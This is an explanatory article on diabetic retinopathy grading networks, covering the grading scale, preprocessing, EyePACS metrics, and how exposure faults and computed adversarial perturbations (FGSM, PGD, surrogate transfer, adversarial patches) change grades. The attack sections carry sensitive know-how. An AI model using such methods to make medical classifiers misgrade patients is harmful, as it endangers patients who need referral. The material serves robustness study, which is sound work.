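# Adversarial robustness of neural networks that grade diabetic retinopathy from retinal photographs

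## What does a diabetic retinopathy grading network do, and what could upset it?

Diabetic retinopathy is damage that diabetes does to the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Roughly a third of people with diabetes have it, and without treatment it can cause blindness. Because the early stages often cause no symptoms, many health services regularly photograph the eyes of diabetic patients and have trained graders sort the photographs by severity. Over the past decade, researchers and companies have built deep neural networks that do the same task. A deep neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations containing millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which a computer sets by working through labelled examples.

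Adversarial robustness is how well a grading network keeps giving the right answer when someone deliberately alters its input. Accidental changes to a retinal photograph, such as bad exposure, can also lead to a wrong grade, which is just as bad for the patient. How much alteration a network can tolerate depends a lot on how small the marks of the disease are in the image it receives.

### The disease and its five grades

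Persistently high blood sugar weakens the walls of the smallest vessels in the retina. Some of these capillaries bulge into microaneurysms, the first visible sign of the disease, which appear as tiny red dots on a fundus photograph (a colour photograph of the back of the eye, taken through the pupil). *Predictive modelling of thrombus formation in diabetic retinal microaneurysms* describes how fluid can then leak through the damaged wall and swell the retina, or the microaneurysm can burst and bleed into the surrounding tissue (a haemorrhage). Leakage also leaves yellow-white deposits called hard exudates. As more vessels close, parts of the retina run short of oxygen and the eye grows new vessels in response. These are fragile and bleed, and the scar tissue that forms around them can pull the retina away from the back of the eye.

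Most clinics and researchers record all this on the International Clinical Diabetic Retinopathy scale, which has five steps.

| Grade | Name | What the photograph shows |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | No visible damage |
| 1 | Mild | Microaneurysms only |
| 2 | Moderate | More than microaneurysms, such as haemorrhages or hard exudates, but less than grade 3 |
| 3 | Severe | At least 20 haemorrhages in each quarter of the retina, or beaded veins in two quarters, or prominent abnormal small vessels in one |
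| 4 | Proliferative | New vessels, or bleeding in front of the retina or into the gel that fills the eye |

The numbers for grade 3, which ophthalmologists call the 4-2-1 rule, follow the wording in *Association of Advanced Glycation End Products with Diabetic Retinopathy Severity in Lithuanian Patients*. Diabetic macular oedema, which is swelling at the centre of the retina, has a separate scale.

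Retinopathy is "referable" at grade 2 or above, the usual threshold for sending a patient to an eye specialist. *Extending the diabetic retinopathy screening intervals in Singapore* describes the country's national programme, which asks people with grade 0 or 1 to come back in a year. It refers people with grade 2 within three months and people with grade 4 within a week.

The boundary between grades 1 and 2 is therefore important, but it is not sharp. Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards for evaluating machine learning*, had three retina specialists grade 1,958 photographs separately and then discuss every disagreement until they reached a consensus. The specialists often disagreed about whether a red dot was a microaneurysm or a small haemorrhage, which in an otherwise clean eye determines whether the disease is graded mild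 or moderate. Working alone, they had caught only 74% to 82% of the eyes that the panel finally placed at grade 2 or worse. Some graders also draw the boundary elsewhere. *Comparison of Validity and Reliability of Manual Consensus Grading vs. Automated AI Grading*, from Oslo, allows dot haemorrhages at grade 1. Any figure for a network's errors is therefore somewhat uncertain, because the "correct" grade is a human judgement.

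### One photograph, from camera to grade

*Identifying the Key Components in ResNet-50 for Diabetic Retinopathy Grading from Fundus Images* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2023) describes a fairly standard grading network in enough detail to follow a photograph through it. The camera produces a bright disc on a black background. Software crops the picture to the smallest rectangle that holds the disc and shrinks it to 224 by 224 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, normally stored as a whole number from 0 to 255. The software rescales these values to run from 0 to 1, subtracts the average over the training photographs and divides by their standard deviation. The network receives the resulting 150,528 numbers, each measuring how far a red, green or blue value is from the training average.

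The network itself, ResNet-50, is a convolutional network with 50 layers. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights across the image. At each position it multiplies the weights by the values underneath and adds up the products, which gives a map with high values wherever the local pattern matches the grid. The first layer of ResNet-50 uses a grid of 7 by 7 and moves it two pixels at a time, so the map is 112 values wide. A pooling step then keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood and halves the width again, to 56. Later layers repeat the operation on the maps from earlier ones and respond to larger and more complicated patterns. At the end the network averages each remaining map to a single number, and a last layer combines those numbers into five scores, z₀ to z₄, one for each grade. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

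pₖ = exp(zₖ) / [exp(z₀) + exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + exp(z₃) + exp(z₄)]

The grade is the k with the highest probability.

Developers seldom train the whole network from scratch. They take one already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled everyday photographs, replace its last layer and continue training on fundus photographs. *A Survey on Deep-Learning-Based Diabetic Retinopathy Classification* (Sebastian, Elharrouss and colleagues, 2023) lists dozens of grading studies, in which the same few designs (VGG, Inception, ResNet) recur. During training, a formula called the loss measures how wrong the output is, and the computer calculates the gradient, which shows which way to adjust each weight to reduce the loss.

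Software can also turn the network's output into a grade in other ways. The network can return one number between 0 and 4, which the software rounds. Krause and colleagues used a cascade of thresholds. If the probability of proliferative disease passed a set threshold, the eye got grade 4. Otherwise the software tried severe, then moderate, then mild, and an eye that passed none got grade 0. A designer can set the thresholds to make some mistakes less likely than others. Krause and colleagues chose theirs to favour caution, and of the 56 photographs that their system graded two or more grades away from the specialists' consensus, 53 were graded too high and three too low.

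Shrinking the photograph loses more detail than any other step. In *A Generic Pixel Pitch Calibration Method for Fundus Camera via Automated ROI Extraction*, Long, Xu and colleagues (2022) measured 40,600 photographs with a 45-degree field of view, a common width in screening. The field was on average 6.4 times as wide as the optic disc, the pale spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye. Using their figure of 1.92 mm for the disc, the photograph covers about 12.3 mm of retina. Multiplying the angle (0.785 radians) by the eye's focal length of 17 mm gives a similar width, 13.4 mm. When the photograph is shrunk to 224 pixels across, each pixel covers 55 to 60 µm (thousandths of a millimetre) of retina, compared with 6 or 7 µm in the original.

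*Computer aided quantification for retinal lesions in patients with moderate and severe non-proliferative diabetic retinopathy* gives the width of microaneurysms as 12 to 100 µm and says they become distinguishable in a fundus photograph at about 30 µm. After the photograph is shrunk, a visible one is between half a pixel and just under two pixels wide. *Characterization of In Vivo Retinal Lesions of Diabetic Retinopathy Using Adaptive Optics Scanning Laser Ophthalmoscopy*, which used a much sharper imaging method on 52 microaneurysms, found a range of 46 to 168 µm, so the largest may span three pixels. Shrinking also makes the small ones fainter. A 30 µm dot covers about a fifth of the pixel it falls in, so if the software averages the light over that pixel, a dot 40 brightness steps darker than its surroundings makes the pixel only 8 or 9 steps darker.

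### The EyePACS photographs and how to score a network

Much of the research uses one public collection of photographs from EyePACS, an American screening network. Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions, released the collection for a contest in 2015. It holds 88,702 photographs, one of each eye of 44,351 patients, and the organisers split it into 35,126 for training, 10,906 for validation and 42,670 for testing. Ophthalmologists gave each photograph one of the five grades. The photographs came from several makes of camera in varied conditions, and many are blurred or unevenly lit.

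Most of the EyePACS photographs also show healthy eyes. In the training set, 25,810 photographs (73.5%) are grade 0, and 708 (2.0%) show proliferative disease, the rarest grade. The other three grades make up the remaining 24.5%, and Conquer, Lambolais and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensive Review of Open-Source Fundus Image Databases for Diabetic Retinopathy Diagnosis*, note that grade 2 is more common than grade 1. Healthy eyes also make up most of the private set of 46,865 photographs, mostly from Mexico, that Galdran, Chelbi and colleagues (2020) used in *Non-uniform Label Smoothing for Diabetic Retinopathy Grading from Retinal Fundus Images*. In that set, 67.1% showed no disease, 2.7% mild disease, 14.6% moderate, 0.5% severe and 1.5% proliferative, and the other 13.7% were too poor to grade.

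Plain accuracy is close to useless for judging a grading network when most photographs are grade 0, meaning no retinopathy. A program that returned grade 0 for every EyePACS training photograph would be right 73.5% of the time without detecting any retinopathy.

Two other figures measure the two kinds of error separately. Sensitivity is the share of diseased eyes that the network flags, and specificity is the share of healthy eyes that it does not flag. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have referable disease and a network has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%. It catches 90 of the 100, misses ten, and sends 90 healthy people to a specialist. Its accuracy is 90%, the same as that of a program that referred nobody.

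Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity but reduces specificity. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) summarises performance over all possible thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen diseased eye gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, so random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a network that scores every diseased eye above every healthy one has an AUC of 1.

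For the full five-step scale the usual measure is quadratic-weighted kappa, which the Kaggle contest also used:

κ = 1 − (Σ wᵢⱼ oᵢⱼ) / (Σ wᵢⱼ eᵢⱼ), with wᵢⱼ = (i − j)² / 16

Here oᵢⱼ is the number of photographs to which the human gave grade i and the network grade j, and eᵢⱼ is the number expected if the network assigned its grades at random in the same proportions. The weight w penalizes larger errors more heavily, so grading a proliferative eye as healthy counts 16 times as much as an error of one grade. Perfect agreement gives 1, chance agreement gives 0, and the program that always assigns grade 0 also gets 0.

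Kappa can rise when a network makes fewer large errors, even if it doesn't assign the exact grade more often. Huang and colleagues first trained a network with cross-entropy, which treats all wrong grades alike, and then switched to the squared distance between the predicted and true grades. The network got no better at assigning the exact grade, but the share of proliferative eyes that it graded as healthy fell from 7.9% to 1.0%, and kappa rose from 0.803 to 0.824.

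In the same experiments, shrinking the photographs made grading less accurate. Kappa on the EyePACS test set was 0.64 with photographs 128 pixels wide, 0.74 at 256 pixels and 0.80 at 512. It rose only to 0.82 at 1,024 pixels, where each photograph took 16 times as much computation as at 256. Krause and colleagues saw a similar levelling-off. Higher resolution raised their AUC for detecting grade 1 or worse from 0.952 to 0.984, with little gain beyond about 450 pixels. At that width a pixel covers just under 30 µm, about the size of the smallest microaneurysm a person can make out, which may be why the gain levels off there. When they scored the network against a simple majority vote of the specialists, the gain from resolution shrank to about 1%, because less careful labelling hides the benefit of seeing small details.

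Another way to avoid the problem is to cut the photograph into patches and shrink it less. Yıldız and Zan (2026), in *A Patch-Based Attention Framework for Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Severity Grading Using Fundus Images*, raised accuracy from 0.817 to 0.852 with 25 patches. That is about 13 more correct grades on their test set of 366 photographs, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

### Where automated grading is in use

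Automated grading is in use in 2026, but adoption is uneven. The National Health Service in the United Kingdom invites people aged 12 and over who have diabetes for eye screening every one or two years. The UK National Screening Committee, which advises it, does not currently recommend automated grading. *UK NSC consults on use of artificial intelligence in the diabetic eye screening programme* (2026), published in May, reports on a new evidence review, which found that some systems match the first human grader and could go into trials in real services. It also found that most systems are as good as people at finding more severe disease, but most are worse at recognising an eye with no disease. The committee took comments until 3 August 2026 before reconsidering its recommendation. Scotland has used an older autograder, built on hand-written rules, since 2011.

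The strongest evidence on commercial products comes from a comparison on about 1.2 million images from the English service, in which only eight of 32 candidate systems reached the final analysis. The New Indian Express' *Bengaluru med-tech firm's AI system demonstrates high accuracy for mass diabetic eye screening* gives one maker's figures of 87% sensitivity for referable disease and about 97% for proliferative disease, but the company chose which of its results to present.

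In the United States, a clinic can bill for a grade that software produces without a doctor, under a code that dates from 2021. *Artificial Intelligence in Diabetic Retinopathy and Diabetic Macular Edema* cites an analysis in which fewer than 5% of diabetic patients had such screening between 2019 and 2023. Bonavitacola (2026), in *AAO 2026*, a report from the American Academy of Ophthalmology's October meeting, gives more recent figures from Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts. Over three years, the group put cameras with automated grading into 20 clinics and carried out just over 4,000 examinations. The result goes straight to the patient and the primary care doctor within 30 seconds. It was positive in 18% of cases. In more than a quarter of examinations, the camera could not get a picture good enough for a result.

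### What can upset the grade

That last figure points to the most ordinary problem, a bad photograph. The flash may be too strong or too weak, the patient may move, or a cataract may cloud the view. Dust on the lens can leave a dot that looks very like a microaneurysm, and the same dot then appears in patient after patient. Krause and colleagues found that such artefacts accounted for 20% of the errors in the majority grades of three ophthalmologists. Screening programmes have rules for rejecting the worst photographs. In Singapore, for instance, a photograph is ungradable if the grader cannot see the vessels close to the centre of vision.

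A good photograph can also be unlike the ones the network learned from. Conquer and colleagues compared the colours in 22 public collections and found clear differences, as expected given the range of cameras. During preparation, software subtracts the average of the training photographs from each new one, so a camera with a redder cast shifts every red value the network receives in the same direction. Patients also differ, and the UK National Screening Committee found that performance varied with where a system was used and, for some systems, may vary with ethnicity or age.

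In a deliberate perturbation, someone computes a change to the photograph in order to alter the grade. A tester can estimate how often the network fails with poor exposure or an unfamiliar camera by collecting enough photographs. An attacker, however, searches for the change that most disrupts the grading of a particular photograph, and a low error rate on ordinary photographs does not limit the errors this search may find. The search uses the same gradient calculation as training, which calculates how the loss changes with each weight, but applies it to each pixel instead.

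The altered photograph is an adversarial example if it makes the network err although the disease in it is the same. Researchers usually fix in advance how far any pixel value may change, and call this perturbation limit ε (epsilon). A limit of 1/255 allows one brightness step up or down, and 8/255 allows eight, about 3% of the full range. The limit applies to each value separately, so an attacker may change all 150,528 of them at once. A change of eight steps is hard to notice on a screen, but it is about as much as the 30 µm microaneurysm in the earlier calculation darkened its pixel. A faint perturbation can therefore change a pixel about as much as the evidence for grade 1 does.

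In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network's weights and can calculate the gradient directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks the weights. Some black-box attackers repeatedly submit altered photographs and watch how the network's outputs change. Others prepare the perturbation on a surrogate, a substitute network of their own, and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the target. Surrogates are easy to make here because EyePACS is public, there are few popular designs, and Huang and colleagues have put both their code and their trained networks online. Outsiders mostly cannot tell how closely any of these surrogates resembles a commercial product.

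Two numbers describe the outcome of an attack. The attack success rate is the share of images whose grade the attack makes wrong, and robust accuracy is the network's accuracy on the attacked images. If a network grades 80% of photographs correctly and an attack makes 90% of those grades wrong, its robust accuracy is 8%.

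## What do ordinary exposure faults do to the grade?

A photograph that is slightly too dark or too bright still shows the disease, but it gives the network different pixel values. If the fault is severe enough, the lesions disappear from the image file and no software can restore them.

### Why the retina is hard to light

A fundus camera has to light the retina and photograph it through the same small opening, the pupil. The inside of the eye is also curved, so some light bounces from one part of the retina to another before it leaves. *Adversarial Exposure Attack on Diabetic Retinopathy Imagery* (Cheng, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2020) lists both effects as causes of uneven shading. According to *Modeling and Enhancing Low-quality Retinal Fundus Images* (2020), light in the room can also disrupt the camera's automatic exposure, which changes the brightness of the whole picture, and the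 gap between the eye and the instrument can leave one region darker than the rest.

Small pupils let in less light, and the flash makes them even smaller. In *The diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care* (Krogh, Ørskov and colleagues, 2026), staff in ten Danish general practices worked without the eye drops that widen the pupil, so they darkened the room and waited at least 20 seconds between photographs. Quality controllers still judged 18.6% of the photographs too poor to grade. The patients in those photographs were 62.7 years old on average, compared with 59.3 for the whole group.

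A cloudy lens is another common cause. *Barriers and Enablers Influencing the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence for Diabetic Retinopathy*, a 2025 review of screening programmes, gives rates of ungradable photographs from 3% to 24%. Six of the studies it reviewed cited cataract or other cloudiness in the eye as a cause, and two cited small pupils. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* describes an Indian programme in which 21 of the 50 eyes that human graders could not grade had a cataract. The state of the lens also affects a network's performance. In 2020, *Technical and imaging factors influencing performance of deep learning systems* reported an AUC for referable retinopathy of 0.833 in eyes with their natural lens and 0.918 in eyes with an artificial one.

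The choice of camera matters too. Brant, Nakayama and colleagues (2024), in *Image quality comparison of AirDoc portable retina camera versus eyer*, photographed the same Brazilian patients with two portable cameras after widening their pupils with drops. Lighting problems affected 75.2% of the Eyer photographs and 40.7% of the AirDoc ones, while focus problems affected 7.2% of the Eyer photographs and 20.4% of the AirDoc ones. These percentages match whole numbers of photographs only if the ungradable ones are excluded (94 of 125 for the Eyer's lighting, for example), so most of the badly lit photographs were still gradable. Only 3.1% of the Eyer photographs were ungradable, compared with 16.3% of the AirDoc ones, despite the Eyer's more frequent lighting problems.

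### How a fault changes the pixel values

Cheng, Juefei-Xu and colleagues describe an exposure fault as a multiplication:

Xᵉ = X ⊙ E

X is the photograph with correct lighting, E is the exposure map, and ⊙ multiplies each pixel of X by the value of E at the same place. A value of 1 leaves the pixel unchanged, 0.5 halves its light and 2 doubles it. If the whole photograph is too dark, E is the same number below 1 everywhere. If the lighting is uneven, E varies smoothly from one side to the other.

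The camera then adds some random noise, rounds each value to a whole number and cuts off anything above 255:

stored value = min(255, round(E × X + noise))

Multiplying pixel values by a brightness factor does not by itself destroy information. Suppose healthy retina has a value of 120 and a microaneurysm a value of 80. With half the light, these become 60 and 40, and a program that had the map of brightness factors could double them to recover the originals. A grading network usually does not have this map, so all its inputs are lower than normal and the difference between the microaneurysm and its surroundings falls from 40 to 20.

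Noise makes the loss permanent, because brightening the photograph afterwards restores the difference of 40 brightness steps but multiplies the noise by the same factor. The table continues the example, assuming noise of 4 steps at every light level.

| Map value | Retina | Microaneurysm | Difference | Noise after brightening back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 80 | 40 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 60 | 40 | 20 | 8 |
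| 0.1 | 12 | 8 | 4 | 40 |
| 0.02 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 200 |

At a tenth of the light, the noise is as large as the difference in brightness between the lesion and healthy retina, so many healthy pixels look as dark as the lesion. A dot 30 µm wide covers about 17 pixels of the original photograph, and averaging over them cuts the noise to about a quarter. At a fiftieth of the light, averaging is not enough to make the lesion stand out, and even without noise the camera would round both the healthy retina's 2.4 and the lesion's 1.6 to 2. In a real camera, part of the noise comes from the random arrival of light and shrinks as the light does, so the loss is less steep than in the table.

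Overexposure removes bright lesions by clipping, because the camera can't store values above 255. Suppose a hard exudate has a value of 230 and the retina around it has a value of 150. With 1.3 times the light, the retina rises to 195 and the exudate would rise to 299 but is stored as 255, so the difference between them shrinks from 80 to 60. With 1.7 times the light, both are stored as 255, and dividing by 1.7 afterwards gives 150 for both, which doesn't recover the exudate. A dark dot with an original value of 110 would still be visible at 187, and would reach 255 only with about 2.3 times the light. Overexposure therefore mainly threatens exudates, while underexposure mainly threatens microaneurysms and small haemorrhages, which are the evidence for the early grades.

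A very dark photograph can also cause errors before it reaches the network. Software has to find the bright disc to crop it, and *retinalysis-fundusprep* (2025) reports that its tool for this step made errors on 0.2% of a varied set of photographs, and that the ones it got wrong were all very dark. An older tool failed on 1.9% of the same set.

### The EyeQ quality labels

The most widely used quality labels for this kind of research come from EyeQ, a dataset introduced in *Evaluation of Retinal Image Quality Assessment Networks in Different Color-spaces* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2019). Two experts sorted 28,792 of the EyePACS photographs by blur, uneven lighting, low contrast and artefacts. A "Good" photograph has none of these faults. A "Usable" one has slight faults, but an ophthalmologist can still identify the main structures and the lesions, and any uneven lighting leaves more than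 80% of the retina readable. A "Reject" photograph does not allow a full and reliable diagnosis. The experts considered all eye diseases, so some rejected photographs still show retinopathy clearly enough to grade.

The counts in the table combine the training and test photographs. The last column gives the accuracy of a ResNet-50, one of the three grading networks, on the test photographs.

| Quality | Photographs | Grade 2 or worse | Grade 4 | Accuracy |
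|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 16,817 | 17.4% | 0.6% | 91.5% |
| Usable | 6,435 | 22.1% | 3.0% | 91.5% |
| Reject | 5,540 | 27.8% | 6.4% | 90.7% |

Severe disease is more common in eyes with poor photographs. Of the 648 eyes with proliferative retinopathy, 353 (54%) are in the Reject group. The disease itself may be partly responsible, since blood in the gel of the eye blocks the view. A programme that discarded poor photographs and treated those patients as healthy would miss many of the people who most need treatment.

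Fu and colleagues' other two networks also lost less than two percentage points of accuracy between Good and Reject. The networks had trained on the whole EyePACS training set, which includes over- and underexposed photographs. The test also has a weakness, because a single clinician graded each EyePACS photograph (*Replication study*, 2018). If poor lighting hid a haemorrhage from that clinician, the reference grade leaves it out too, and a network that misses it is marked correct. Tests on EyeQ can therefore detect only errors on lesions that a person could still see.

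Lee, Asnir and colleagues (2025), in *FundaQ-8*, found a much larger effect on the same photographs. They scored quality with their own network and merged the five grades into three. Their retinopathy detector was right on 73.6% of good photographs, 48.5% of medium ones and 54.6% of bad ones. This is weak evidence for the size of the effect, because medium photographs oddly did worse than bad ones, and the paper prints the same figure for accuracy, sensitivity, specificity and F1 score within each group, which suggests a mistake in the calculation.

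### Tests that change only brightness or contrast

Quality labels mix several faults, so to separate them, researchers start with good photographs and add one fault at a time. The most recent tests of brightness use networks that sort photographs by disease instead of grading retinopathy, so they give only indirect evidence about grading.

Two of these tests, both from 2026, use RETFound, a large network pretrained on 1.6 million retinal images and then adapted to a particular task. In *RetinaGuard*, Sulman, Saeed and colleagues (2026) adapted it to recognise 24 diseases and tested it on 640 photographs. They added darkening, overexposure, loss of contrast, blur, compression and loss of part of the field of view, each at increasing strength. They counted a decision as unsafe if the network was wrong about whether the eye was normal or missed a disease. On clean photographs, 35.8% of decisions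 were unsafe. As the faults grew stronger, the average AUC fell gradually but the share of unsafe decisions rose sharply.

One likely reason is that AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose two diseased eyes score 0.8 and 0.6, two healthy eyes score 0.3 and 0.1, and the network flags anything above 0.5. If a fault halves every score, the diseased eyes still rank above the healthy ones, so the AUC is still 1, but the network no longer flags either diseased eye.

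Sulman and colleagues also trained a second program to estimate, mainly from RETFound's own uncertainty, how likely each decision was to be unsafe. The estimate correctly rose as photographs darkened, but it fell at the most severe levels of overexposure and contrast loss, so the worst photographs could be rated safer than milder ones. One setting was meant to limit unreviewed unsafe decisions to 5% of all cases, but they reached 53.1% under the worst fault. With a quality gate in place, the highest rate was 28.0%, under severe contrast loss.

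Similarly, in an earlier grading network, *DR|GRADUATE* (2019), uncertainty tended to rise with blur but did not change with contrast. Its developers explained that they had varied brightness and contrast during training, which probably made the network robust to both. They may be right, but steady uncertainty is desirable only if the grades also stay correct.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Fundus Image Classification via Ring-Based Retinal Vasculature Features*, tested which parts of a photograph RETFound uses to classify it as healthy, diabetic retinopathy or glaucoma. They altered the background but left the vessels and optic disc unchanged. Accuracy fell from 80.6% to 76.0% when they evened out the background's brightness, to 76.3% when they reduced its contrast, and to 72.5% when they evened out its colour. Changing all three together lowered accuracy to 68.2%. Painting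 over the lesions that a detection program had found barely changed accuracy (80.3%). RETFound apparently relied more on the background's general appearance, which lighting faults also change, than on those lesions. However, the background also contains real signs of disease, and the detector may have missed some lesions, so the experiment does not show how much of the loss comes from lighting alone.

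*MedMNIST-C* (Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig, 2024) is a standard collection of damaged medical images. It includes a small set of fundus photographs with retinopathy grades, damaged by darkening, contrast loss, blur, noise and compression, each at five strengths. It has no brightened fundus photographs, so it cannot be used to measure the effect of clipping. The paper averages its results over faults, and mostly over 12 kinds of image too. On that average, the balanced accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 75.4% to 56.2%, while that of a vision transformer, a newer design, fell from 78.9% to 72.0%.

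A small drop in accuracy can also mean that a model was bad to begin with. *On the Robustness of Medical Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested how well models that match pictures with written descriptions could tell normal fundus photographs from abnormal ones. One medical model, BioMedCLIP, was right on about 21% of photographs whether they were clean, altered in brightness or altered in contrast. The task had only two possible answers, and BioMedCLIP seems to have given the same one for nearly every photograph.

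### Blur and noise

Recent tests on the five-step scale mostly cover blur, noise and resolution. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Quasi-multimodal-based pathophysiological feature learning for retinal disease diagnosis*, built a network that generates other kinds of eye image from the fundus photograph and then grades all of them together. Its kappa was 0.861 on clean photographs, 0.842 with mild blur, 0.838 with distortion and 0.833 with sharpening. They did not test exposure, so these figures don't measure how well the network would grade a dark photograph.

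The losses are larger when the photographs come from collections the network was not trained on. *Look at What Matters* (2026) compared nine training methods on three such collections. With ordinary training, kappa was 0.648 on clean photographs and fell by 0.053 with blur, 0.059 at half resolution and 0.065 with sensor noise. With the best method, kappa was 0.704 on clean photographs and fell by 0.004 with blur and 0.036 with noise. The noise result may be more relevant to dark photographs because underexposure makes noise more prominent, although it also reduces brightness and contrast.

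### Missed disease or false alarms?

Faults in a photograph can cause missed disease or false alarms. Lost contrast hides lesions, while glare, dust and dark blotches add shapes that look like them.

Krogh and colleagues' Danish study gives some evidence that software misses disease in poor photographs. Its patients had a second examination at an eye clinic, with widened pupils and a different camera, so the reference diagnosis did not depend on the poor photographs. The screening software rejected none of the photographs. Its sensitivity for any retinopathy was 73.7% on all 336 photographs and 80.0% after the researchers removed the 62 poor ones. Subtracting the second set of results from the first shows that, in those 62, the software missed two of the four diseased eyes and wrongly flagged two of the 58 healthy ones (3%). Among the better photographs, it missed three of 15 diseased eyes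 and wrongly flagged 29 of 259 healthy ones (11%). The software counts red lesions, and it seems to have found fewer of them, real or false, in poor photographs. The numbers are very small, and the software uses a support vector machine, an older method, instead of a deep network.

Brant and colleagues found a similar result when they compared cameras. Grading from the AirDoc photographs had a sensitivity of only 50.3% and a specificity of 81.8%, measured against the Eyer photographs of the same eyes. The AirDoc's more distinctive problem was focus, so lighting was probably not the main cause.

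General-purpose models have tended towards false alarms. In *Understanding the robustness of vision-language models to medical image artefacts*, Cheng, Ong and colleagues (2025) tested several models from 2024 and 2025 on fundus photographs with real faults, 50 from healthy eyes and 50 from eyes with retinopathy. MedGemma, a medical model, lost 41% of the accuracy and 77.5% of the specificity it had on clean photographs, so it called many more healthy eyes diseased. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 models became more sensitive but less accurate, probably because they mistook artefacts for lesions. The study did not separate lighting from other faults.

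The direction of the error also depends on what the system does with a photograph it cannot grade. In one programme in the 2025 review, the software classed 36% of photographs as ungradable, compared with 16% for an ophthalmologist. It referred 41% of cases, whereas manual grading would have referred 24%.

### Why the average is no guide to the worst case

Accidental exposure faults affect some patients more than others. A camera with a badly aligned lamp puts nearly the same exposure map on every patient it photographs, and older patients are more likely to have small pupils and cloudy lenses, which can also cause faults. Suppose a network is right on 90% of good photographs and 50% of badly lit ones, and 5% of photographs are badly lit. Its overall accuracy is 88%, even though half the patients with badly lit photographs get a wrong grade.

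An average also covers only the faults that happened to occur in the test. For any one photograph there are a great many possible exposure maps, and two different error rates follow from them:

- average error = the share of wrong grades when each photograph gets a map at random
- worst-case error = the share of photographs for which at least one map gives a wrong grade

If a network grades each of 1,000 photographs wrongly under one map in every hundred, a test with one random map per photograph will find about ten errors, an average error of 1%. The worst-case error is 100%, because every photograph has some map that causes a wrong grade. Trying 100 random maps on a single photograph would find a harmful one 63% of the time, and trying 300 would find one 95% of the time. Someone who can use the network's gradient can compute a harmful map instead of searching at random.

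## How little added noise does it take to change the grade?

Someone who has a grading network's weights can make it misgrade every photograph in a test set by changing each pixel value by no more than one brightness step out of 255. Someone without the weights has to design the noise on a surrogate network and rely on it transferring to the target. Such attacks range from complete success to almost no effect, depending mainly on how similar the surrogate is to the target.

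### How to compute the perturbation

An attack leaves the weights alone and adjusts the photograph to make the loss larger. If x is the photograph, y the correct answer, h the network and ℓ the loss, the attacker looks for

x_adv = the x′ that maximises ℓ(h(x′), y), with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i

*Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems* (Ma, Niu and colleagues, 2019) uses this form. An untargeted attack succeeds if the network gives any wrong grade, while a targeted attack must produce a particular one, such as grade 0. The attacker can also restrict the changes in other ways. For example, *Adversarial Exposure Attack on Diabetic Retinopathy Imagery Grading* (2020) computes changes in exposure instead of separate changes to each pixel.

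A very simple network shows why tiny changes can be enough. Suppose it multiplies each of the 150,528 pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 1, by a weight and adds up the products and a constant to get a score s. It then turns the score into a probability of referable retinopathy:

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

Let the weights have an average size of 0.01, ignoring their signs. Changing a single value by one brightness step moves the score by only 0.00004. But the attacker can raise every value that has a positive weight and lower every value that has a negative one, so that all the small effects add up:

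shift in score = ε × Σ|wᵢ| = (1/255) × 150,528 × 0.01 ≈ 5.9

An eye with a 5% probability of referable disease has a score of −2.94. The attack raises the score to 2.96, a probability of 95%.

Random noise of the same size barely changes the score, because the effects of the individual pixel changes mostly cancel. If every weight has a size of 0.01 and each pixel value goes up or down one step at random, the score typically moves by 0.015, enough to raise a probability of 5% to about 5.1%.

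Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, confirmed this difference between computed and random noise on real grading networks. They computed perturbations that lowered the AUC for referable retinopathy from 0.86 to 0.44, then shuffled the changes randomly among the pixels. With the shuffled noise, which had exactly the same strength, the AUC was 0.85.

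A deep network is not linear, but it consists largely of weighted sums. As Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, note, researchers generally trace adversarial examples to these linear parts. For a small enough change, the gradient plays the same role as the weights in the simple example. If gᵢ is the gradient of the loss for pixel value i, changing that value by δᵢ raises the loss by about gᵢδᵢ. The best choice within the limit is therefore to move every value by the full ε in the direction of its gradient's sign. This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

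x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ ℓ(h(x), y))

FGSM needs only one gradient calculation, but it assumes that the gradient stays the same all the way to the limit. In a deep network it changes along the way, so some pixels end up moving in the wrong direction. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps of size α and recalculates the gradient after each one:

xᵗ = Π(xᵗ⁻¹ + α · sign(∇ₓ ℓ(h(xᵗ⁻¹), y)))

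The projection Π moves any value beyond the limit back to the limit. Suppose ε is two brightness steps, α is half a step and a pixel starts at 120. Four upward moves take it to 122. A fifth would take it to 122.5, so the projection returns it to 122. If the gradient then changes sign, the pixel moves down again. PGD usually starts from a random point within the limit. Ma and colleagues took 20 steps of ε/10, enough to move a pixel from one end of its allowed range to the other.

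### What happened to referral decisions

Finlayson and colleagues made one of the first tests on fundus photographs. They combined the EyePACS training and test sets, relabelled each photograph as referable or not, and split the patients so that about 88% of photographs were for training and 12% for testing. They attacked a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, using 20 steps of PGD and limiting the change to each pixel value to 0.02. That is about five brightness levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1, and about two and a half if they run from −1 to 1.

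For the black-box test, the researchers computed the perturbations on a second, separately trained ResNet-50. They also tried adversarial patches, which are visible pictures that cover part of the photograph and can contain any pixel values. The software computes a single patch that makes the wrong answer as likely as possible on average across many photographs, positions, rotations and sizes, so the patch works on photographs the attacker has never had. As a control, they made ordinary patches from the photographs that the network had classified most confidently.

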